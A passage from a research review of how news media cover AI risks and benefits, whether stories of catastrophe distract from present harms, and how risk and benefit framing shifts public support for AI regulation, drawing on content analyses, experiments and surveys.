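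Sanchis also found that coverage had become more negative. Positive stories fell from 57 percent of coverage in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026, and negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent. A change in the sample could explain some of this, since Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes the 2025 edition as covering 37 markets. Sanchis also gives no agreement scores for the coding, so small differences in her figures deserve little weight, though a 15-point rise in negative coverage is harder to dismiss.

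The OECD notes on its monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Someone who reads only about incidents would not notice that their share has fallen.

### Does catastrophe dominate?

Distant dangers made up little of the coverage in the counts of news stories, although critics of the industry often argue that they take up too much of the debate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that big AI companies flood "the zone with potential future risks".

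Before ChatGPT, news coverage rarely mentioned existential risk from AI. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample of articles from July 2021 to June 2022, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present, and the most common complaint, found in 53 percent, was that AI did not work well enough.

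For the next two years, the closest figures come from Allaham and colleagues' category for AI safety, failures and limitations, which appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles that reported harms and 21.4 percent of Israeli ones. It covers both extinction and ordinary faults, such as chatbots with weak guardrails, so the share for extinction alone must be lower. The category isn't a strict upper limit, because a story about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon would probably count as malicious use.

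In Sanchis's count for 2026, 13 percent of the sources of distrust were AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight, and 1 percent were AI that makes biological, chemical or other dangerous materials easier to produce. "AI as an existential threat" was one of the 16 storylines she tracked, but the four most prominent were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race.

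Sanchis's figures for 2025 give the common belief some support, since loss of human oversight was the leading risk that year. But loss of oversight includes cases that are not catastrophic, such as a bank letting software reject loans without review. Sanchis also says that autonomous weapons were among the risks that overtook loss of oversight in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with her breakdown, where weapons made up 8 percent.

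João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023 comes closest to contradicting these counts. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. This is compatible with the low shares elsewhere, because a comparison can recur across newspapers and still appear in a minority of stories. But it suggests that an article about something else can still convey fear of catastrophe, which a coder looking for explicit mentions of extinction would miss.

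Catastrophe did not dominate AI news by volume up to mid-2026, but it could still dominate the stories people remember. These counts give equal weight to a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate and a short item about office software. The summer's break-ins and the September warnings may also have raised catastrophe's share of coverage considerably.

### Left and right

Political differences in AI coverage are larger than most of the differences between countries. Allaham and colleagues grouped American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Among articles that reported harms, 25.7 percent of those from right-wing outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 36.7 percent of those from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets more often covered malicious use (43.1 percent against 36.2) and discrimination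 and toxicity (36.1 against 24.9).

The last pair of figures seems surprising given older British research, which found that left-leaning outlets were the ones that stressed discrimination and bias. The explanation is that the two sides count different things as discrimination. Right-wing American outlets wrote about image generators that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porscha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. GPT-4o put all of these stories in the same category, so two outlets with identical percentages could be asking for opposite laws.

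In covering AI safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and the loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this difference with examples but do not measure it, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 articles, so it needs further study. Centre-right outlets don't fit a simple left-right split, as they covered socioeconomic and environmental harms more than any other group, at 40.2 percent.

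An outlet's readership may matter as much as its politics. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 58 percent of articles in The Wall Street Journal mainly stressed AI's benefits, compared with 38 percent in The New York Times and 29 percent in The Washington Post. The Journal is right-leaning, but it is also written for business readers. Despite its favourable view of the technology, it also criticised AI hype, sometimes in its headlines.

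### Who gets quoted

Industry led British coverage of AI in 2018. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises an Oxford analysis of eight months of reporting in six outlets. Nearly 60 percent of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Twelve percent mentioned Elon Musk.

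Industry also came first in later counts. People from companies appeared in 155 of Vicsek and colleagues' 208 articles, or about three in four, while activists appeared in eight. In Sanchis's chart for 2026, chief executives make up 30 percent of commentators, other senior executives 25 percent, regulators 22 percent and academics 14 percent. (In her summary, she puts chief executives alone at almost half, which doesn't match the chart.) These numbers don't show a trend because they measure different things. The earlier count is the share of articles based on industry sources, Vicsek and colleagues' is the share that cite any industry source, and Sanchis's is a share of the people commenting.

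News articles about AI mainly stress benefits much more often when the people they cite have a stake in the product under discussion. Vicsek and colleagues, who counted university researchers developing a system as having a stake in it, found that 71 percent of articles citing only people with a stake mainly stressed benefits. The figure was 46 percent for articles that also cited others, and 12 percent for articles that cited nobody with a stake.

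The sources did not necessarily cause the tone, since a story's subject can influence both. A reporter describing a useful product will naturally call its maker, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. Journalists can also be critical without quoting a critic. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal.

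Quoting industry no longer always produces positive coverage. Sanchis found that chief executives were still the most positive commentators overall. But among the ten AI company heads she ranked, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has warned of catastrophic risks, received 17 percent of the attention, behind Musk at 30 percent and Sam Altman at 28 percent. Anthropic's share of company mentions rose from 4 to 17 percent after it clashed with the American government over military AI and export controls.

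The Oxford researchers had complained that British coverage treated AI as a private commercial matter and left little room for public action. By 2026, this was no longer true of international coverage. When stories assigned responsibility for AI, they named governments and regulators most often (35 percent of cases), slightly ahead of the companies that develop it (32 percent).

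## Whether stories of catastrophe distract from present harms

Stories of AI catastrophe could draw attention away from present harms, even if they fill only a small part of the news. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Present harms are those that people attribute to AI already in use, such as biased decisions, disinformation and job losses. Some critics apply the hypothesis to what the public worries about, others to what newspapers print, funders pay for and legislatures spend their time on. Experiments on these stories have tested only whether they distract the public.

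### The argument from limited attention

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month Nature's editors objected in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that such talk encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the AI researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography among the harms AI already causes, and wrote that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary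 scenarios". University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that academic ethicists also blame the reporters who invite such predictions. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that critics were still making the complaint to the BBC in May 2026, and suggested that companies distract the public deliberately.

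Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority would take attention and resources from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They reasoned that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. Attention is limited too, and public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects because people take cues from each other about where to direct it. They added that rules written with superintelligence in mind might interfere with other rules. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

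Richards and colleagues didn't want research on extinction to stop. They compared it to asteroid defence, on which the world spends little because a strike is so unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price disagreed about when an unlikely disaster can be neglected. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editors, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. He also saw no reason not to care about both present harms and catastrophe.

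Part of this dispute is about how likely extinction is. Shifting some attention to it is sensible if it is a serious possibility, but even a small shift is a waste if it is almost impossible. Richards and colleagues also assumed that attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of others, which can be tested. That attention might instead come from subjects unrelated to AI, or a frightening story might make people more interested in AI's other risks.

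### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they couldn't pick the best-looking results afterwards.

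The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read the headlines and opening lines of five stories, about existential risk for one group, present harms for another and AI's benefits for the third. The control group saw no headlines. The stories were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

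Participants then answered a "capability" question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each of several possible outcomes. From Study 2 onwards, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the answers.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
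| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
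| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not reliably lower any rating of present harms. These findings use the usual P value threshold of 0.05. A P value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many, a few will pass the threshold by chance.

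The only sign of distraction is a 0.42-point drop in concern about present harms in Study 2, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the unadjusted P value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop there is unlikely. The two estimates are about half a point apart, a gap that chance would not easily produce. Study 2's participants were half British and each rated one randomly chosen present harm, while Study 3's were American and rated all of them. Either difference could explain the gap. A simple average of the two estimates is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be very small even if it were real. Hoes and Gilardi write in their abstract that concern about present harms did not diminish, but in their results they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which fits the numbers better.

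Participants in Study 3 also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential risks, and thought present harms were more likely, even when they had just read about catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to distinguish serious harm from extinction.

These questions measure how probable and how serious people think a harm is, not how much it concerns them or what priority they give it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restates the distraction hypothesis in a form these questions would not detect, in which people may accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. Someone who thinks this way could give a biased hiring system the same rating as before but tolerate it.

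The participants also read the headlines only once, whereas someone following the news in the summer of 2026 read about real break-ins for weeks. Repetition could have effects that a single reading does not. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

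### Do worries about AI rise together?

Some defenders of existential-risk talk go further and argue that worries about AI reinforce each other. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest that thinking about extinction leads people to consider the many ways AI could cause harm, including those already visible. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.) This is similar to what psychologists call affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts it with the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, and describes the evidence as mixed.

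The pandemic let researchers test whether a large new worry displaces an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Participants even rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. They found that worry about climate change did not fall as worry about COVID-19 rose, and that the two were positively related. If even a pandemic did not displace worry about the climate, a few headlines about superintelligence seem unlikely to displace worry about jobs.

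Surveys about AI show that people who have one worry tend to have others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that eight separate concerns about AI formed a scale with an alpha of 0.87. This is presumably Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to a set of questions correlate. For eight questions, a value of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two of them.

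That correlation may arise because some people are more sensitive to risk than others and would score high on every worry even if no worry caused another. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe (2026) sorted Americans into four groups by their views of AI risk. The group least worried about AI also thought driving problems in their community least severe, which reading about AI can hardly explain.

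Only an experiment can separate these explanations, and the Zurich results modestly support the idea that worries reinforce each other. Six of the seven changes in the ratings of present harms were increases. In Study 1, the effect on present harms was almost two-thirds as large as the effect on existential risk, but in Study 3 it was weaker and could have been chance. Another possible explanation is that headlines about catastrophe portray AI as powerful, so people who have just read them rate it as more capable of anything, good or bad. That explanation applies less to the likelihood question, but neither increase on that question is statistically reliable.

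Asking people to name their fears produces a different ranking from asking them to rate a list. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears and hopes of 330 people chosen to resemble the US population. The fear of fewer jobs came up 144 times, misinformation 55, uncontrollable AI 49 and bias 26. So the public puts a present harm first, but it does not put every present harm ahead of catastrophe. Discrimination, the harm that critics such as Hanna and Bender emphasise, came up about half as often as uncontrollable AI.

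### Newspaper space, research money and laws

Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, even though worry about climate change did not. They measured attention partly through news and Twitter, where one subject can displace another. Newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time, so stories of catastrophe may distract institutions even if they don't distract the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, similarly concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators.

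The evidence up to mid-2026 mostly suggests that stories about catastrophe have not pushed much else out of newspapers, because counts of news coverage found too few of them to do so. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found the same in Swedish opinion and debate articles, which have more room for speculation than news reports. But these studies measured only each subject's share of coverage. A better test would track coverage of a subject such as facial recognition week by week and check whether it drops when a warning about extinction makes the front page.

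Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, and to steady or growing search interest in the subject. Continued funding does not show how much these organisations would have received if catastrophe had drawn less attention. Funding could also shift without any change in what people worry about. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world where "AI safety" means only preventing catastrophes from future systems. Research on present harms would then automatically become a lower priority for safety funding, and experts on those harms would lose their place in political discussions of AI safety.

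Officials might be easier to distract than the public. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argues that the very large hypothetical numbers in arguments about extinction appeal to decision-makers because they seem precise, while present harms are harder to quantify.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for this kind of distraction in lawmaking and found little. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords adopted the critics' argument and warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. However, the vetoed California bill still took up the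 legislature's time, and critics could fairly answer that lawmakers would have done more about present harms without it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible.

The US Senate's early hearings on AI support the critics' complaint about industry influence more than their complaint that present harms are neglected. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms clearly got time. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, much as Nature's editors had complained. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down, so talk of extinction needn't be the reason.

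The most systematic evidence on policymakers comes from the American states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the risks covered in reports by 18 state committees on AI, almost all from 2023 or later, with those in 65 research documents. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the committee reports and misinformation in 44 percent, both close to their shares in the research. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13 percent of the committee reports, compared with 57 percent of the research documents. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones appeared in none of the committee reports, compared with 48 percent of the research documents. Stories of catastrophe seem to have had little effect on these committees, even though they were working while the warnings of 2023 were still fresh.

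The committees' enthusiasm for AI is more likely than stories of catastrophe to distract them from present harms. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to use AI for economic growth. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, from zero for no mention to two for a substantial discussion. For government services, the reports earned 83 percent of the possible points on benefits and 58 percent on risks. For health, the figures were 63 and 47 percent. For agriculture, the committees described several benefits but mentioned no risks.

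## How risk and benefit framing changes support for regulation

Stories about AI's dangers could raise support for regulation by making readers see AI as riskier and therefore want stricter rules. Stories about its benefits, which the state committees readily wrote about, could do the reverse. Changes in beliefs about AI's risks are easy to detect in experiments, but support for regulation moves only about a fifth to a quarter as far.

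### From message to belief

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of risk and benefit framing in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveying 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". These sentences express the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" frames, which earlier researchers had often found in media messages about AI. A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

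The researchers combined answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the strongest support for the technology. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and alarming sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). A single sentence is unlikely to change views much, and most people have already seen both ideas in films.

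Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Each person saw either an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, two real household robots, the Terminator and Ultron (a villainous AI from the Avengers films), or no picture. The pictures had no detectable effect on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support for AI was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with the Echo and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming one appeared with the film villains. With 16 combinations and roughly 120 people in each, the half-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is imprecise and probably somewhat exaggerated. It still suggests that a picture of a killer robot has more effect when the text is also alarming.

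Social media messages can have similar effects. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 1,035 American participants real tweets about AI image generators. They found that the tweets could change opinions of the technology, but they did not measure support for regulating it.

Longer texts seem to have more effect. An experiment run in May 2024 on a panel of 3,165 Americans, and published in *Science Communication* in 2025, used mock news articles of just over 400 words. The article on benefits, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each pupil. The article on risks covered the same subjects at about the same length, but warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, more surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write.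 A control group read only a definition of AI.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. Compared with the control group, people who had read about benefits were 0.40 points more positive on average, and people who had read about risks were 0.80 points more negative. That is a big shift for one article, and proportionally larger than the one Hoes and Gilardi got from headlines about extinction. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI further, by 0.67 points, while the benefit article raised it by 0.24. (The paper gives exactly the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

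The comparison with the control group has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 829 readers of the benefit article and 877 of the risk article, against 1,330 people in the control group. The readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, and perhaps different in other ways. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids most of this problem, and their beliefs about AI's effects differed by 1.2 points.

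The largest change in beliefs comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with other policies. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. Half of the texts credited a scientist and half credited a news article. A control group read nothing.

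On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. The control group averaged only 8.5, so most people probably had no firm opinion beforehand. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. The negative text also lowered people's view of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it mentioned only energy and emissions. This fits the idea that one worry about AI increases others. The positive text had no comparable effect, perhaps because it was mostly about buildings.

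### From belief to support for rules

Both of these experiments also measured views on regulation, which changed much less. In the *Science Communication* experiment, people who read the risk article rated federal regulation of AI's development 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale. The benefit article had no detectable effect on that question. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, again on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.

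The evidence for the 4.2-point fall is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers write there that positive messages led to lower support for regulation, but the P value was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall was significant only among people whose text credited a news article. The P values are also one-sided, which means they count only results in the direction the researchers predicted. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but it makes the threshold easier to pass. In a two-sided test, which is more common, even the 5.4-point rise would narrowly miss the threshold, with a P value of about 0.054.

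Judging by the P values and group sizes, support rose by about 0.11 standard deviations after a risk message in each experiment. A shift of that size would take a policy from 60 percent support to about 64 percent. This could matter in a close vote, but neither team followed up with participants to see whether the change lasted.

In both experiments, framing changed beliefs much more than it changed support for regulation. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the risk article moved beliefs by 0.80 points and support for regulation by 0.21, about a quarter as much. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative text moved support for regulation by 19 percent as much as it moved beliefs about the environment, and the positive text by 21 percent.

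Framing would naturally change support for regulation less than it changes beliefs about AI's harms, because support doesn't depend only on those beliefs. Someone may believe that AI will improve medicine and want regulators to check that it does. Others may become more worried about AI but doubt that the government could do anything useful.

Messages also seem to change support for a policy more when they fit it closely. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether the government should subsidise heating and cooling systems that use AI. The positive text raised support for this by 15.4 points, three-quarters as much as it moved beliefs, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3 points. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is practically an argument for the subsidy. The negative text described a problem but no rule that would solve it, as news stories about AI misbehaviour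 often do. A reader of a story about the Hugging Face break-in might well be alarmed without knowing which law could have prevented it. None of these experiments used such a story, so their figures are only a rough guide to the effect of a safety scare.

### People who see more risk

Surveys show a stronger relationship between perceived risk and support for rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent personally. They then looked at support for two sets of policies. One set would slow AI development through regulation and public campaigns. The other would ban sentient AI, the development of AI smarter than humans, and data centres large enough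 to train it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, support averaged 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for the bans. People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing down and 0.59 more supportive of the bans. Both estimates control for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics, trust and exposure to AI. Each extra point of perceived risk went with about half a point more support for slowing down.

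Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. After statistical adjustment, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. This gap was about as large as the one between people with high and low levels of education.

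People who thought AI was equally a risk and an opportunity scored 0.21 points lower on support for regulation than people who saw mostly opportunity, so support did not simply rise with perceived risk. Some may have been choosing the middle of every scale without much thought, since about 39 percent of all respondents failed a rather demanding attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

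In their main study, each person compared nine pairs of proposed rules that randomly differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and whether they would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. Because the researchers randomised the proposals, they could conclude that aiming at safety makes a rule more popular. But they did not randomise how risky people thought AI was, so they couldn't conclude that making people more afraid would strengthen the preference.

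### Why these relationships may not be causal

Perceived risk and support for regulation may share a cause. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* reports that concern about AI varies with people's trust in science, their experience with chatbots and whether they prefer precaution to unrestricted innovation. A generally cautious person will probably see more danger in AI and want more rules for it, as she would for most new technologies. Frightening her further wouldn't necessarily make her want more rules.

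Regulation, and people's existing views about it, could also affect how much risk they perceive. Someone who already wants technology companies reined in has a reason to believe that their products are dangerous. Others may see governments drafting laws and conclude that there is something to worry about.

The format of a questionnaire can also create a relationship between perceived risk and support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues measured both by asking how far people agreed with a list of statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and they would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing down was reversed, so that agreeing counted as opposition, which removes part of this problem. None of the statements about bans was reversed, and support for bans had the stronger relationship with perceived risk. A standard check gave some reassurance, but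 Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule the problem out and that their data could not test cause and effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risk differently, on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and found a weaker relationship. Their high-risk and low-risk groups were at least two points apart on that scale but differed by only 0.63 points in support for regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' data, a two-point difference in perceived risk was associated with about 0.9 points more support for slowing down. The questions and countries also differ, so the format may explain only some of the difference in results.

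Findings on trust depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. Before any adjustment, people in Bullock and colleagues' survey who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. But people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trust those tend to oppose slowing down. After the researchers adjusted for both kinds of trust and for perceived risk, trust in government went with slightly more support for slowing AI down. The result was stronger when they used a broader measure of trust, but two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from whether people trust them. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between support for regulation and trust in either governments or technology firms.

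Experiments give some idea of how much the surveys exaggerate the effect of pessimism on support for regulation. If the risk article in the *Science Communication* experiment worked only by making people more pessimistic about AI's effects, each point of pessimism raised support by about 0.26 points. That is roughly half the figure for slowing down AI in Bullock and colleagues' survey. The comparison is crude because the two studies asked different questions. The article may also have worked in other ways. For example, it raised people's agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications by 0.31 points.

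The table shows the main results. "General" means the question was about AI or regulation as a whole, and "specific" means it was about a particular type of measure.

| Study | What it measured | Type | Effect of risk | Effect of benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment in *Science Communication* | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | General | +0.21 | None detected |
| Bingaman and colleagues, experiment | Support for AI itself, 0 to 4 | General | −0.09, not significant | +0.09, not significant |
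| Brodeur and colleagues, experiment | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies, −100 to 100 | Specific | +5.4 | −4.2, not significant |
| Brodeur and colleagues, experiment | Subsidies for AI heating and cooling, −100 to 100 | Specific | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, survey | Agreement that AI requires regulation, 1 to 7 | General | +0.63, high against low perceived risk | Not measured separately |
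| Bullock and colleagues, survey | Slowing AI down | Specific | +0.49 standard deviations for each one of perceived risk | Not measured |
| Bullock and colleagues, survey | Bans on some advanced AI | Specific | +0.59 standard deviations for each one of perceived risk | Not measured |

Even the specific questions were not about an actual bill. People can easily agree that AI companies should face stricter rules when nobody has told them what the rules would cost or who would enforce them.

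### Is support already too high to rise?

The small effect of risk messages may be a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone already wants regulation, warnings can persuade few additional people, while messages about AI's benefits could turn many supporters against it. Benefit messages should then change support for regulation more than risk messages do.

In the *Science Communication* experiment, only the risk article had a detectable effect on support for regulation. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the risk message had a slightly larger effect than the benefit message (5.4 points versus 4.2). The benefit message had the larger effect only on support for subsidies. Its close fit with that policy explains this better than a ceiling on support for regulation does.

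These results don't show that risk messages are more powerful than benefit messages. In the *Science Communication* study, the benefit article changed beliefs only half as much as the risk article did, so one would expect it to lower support for regulation by only about 0.1 points. The margin of error was about 0.15, so the study could easily have missed a fall that small. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the margin of error on each effect was between 5 and 6 points, far too wide to distinguish an effect of 5.4 points from one of 4.2.

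Support also had room to rise, since Brodeur and colleagues' control group averaged 41.65 out of 100 on the question about environmental rules. Some participants may already have been at 100, which would have hidden part of the effect, but this can't explain most of the gap between the change in support and the change in beliefs. Even if 30 percent had started at 100, support among the rest would have risen by about 7.8 points instead of 5.4, still far less than the 29-point change in beliefs.

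Ceiling effects matter more when a question allows only yes or no. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, in which about 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI. In their statistical model, whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained almost none of the variation in the answers, but with so few opponents there was little variation to explain. A majority of Americans already favoured regulating AI in March 2020, and few wanted to ban it, according to *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the survey that Bingaman and colleagues used.

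A rough calculation shows that such a ceiling on a yes-or-no question makes both warnings and benefit messages look weak, and does little to make benefit messages look stronger by comparison. Suppose that people's underlying attitudes follow a bell curve and that a warning shifts everyone 0.11 standard deviations toward support, as in the experiments. The warning would add about 4 points to support for a law that 60 percent already favor, but just under 2 points if 90 percent favor it. A benefit message of equal strength would lower support from 90 percent by only slightly more than 2 points, because most supporters are well past the point where a small nudge would change their answer.

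A better test would be to ask people about regulation before they read anything, then compare the effect on those who start out doubtful with the effect on those already in favour. None of these experiments did this.

Asking how strict the rules should be also leaves more room for answers to differ. The German survey asked whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. In Cremaschi and colleagues' model, 48 percent of people who strongly agreed that they feared AI becoming uncontrollable thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The same fear made almost no difference to whether people wanted legal requirements at all. But about 77 percent of respondents had never heard of the EU rules, so many were probably expressing a general feeling about AI rather than judging the law.

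## Whether fear, hope or evidence persuades

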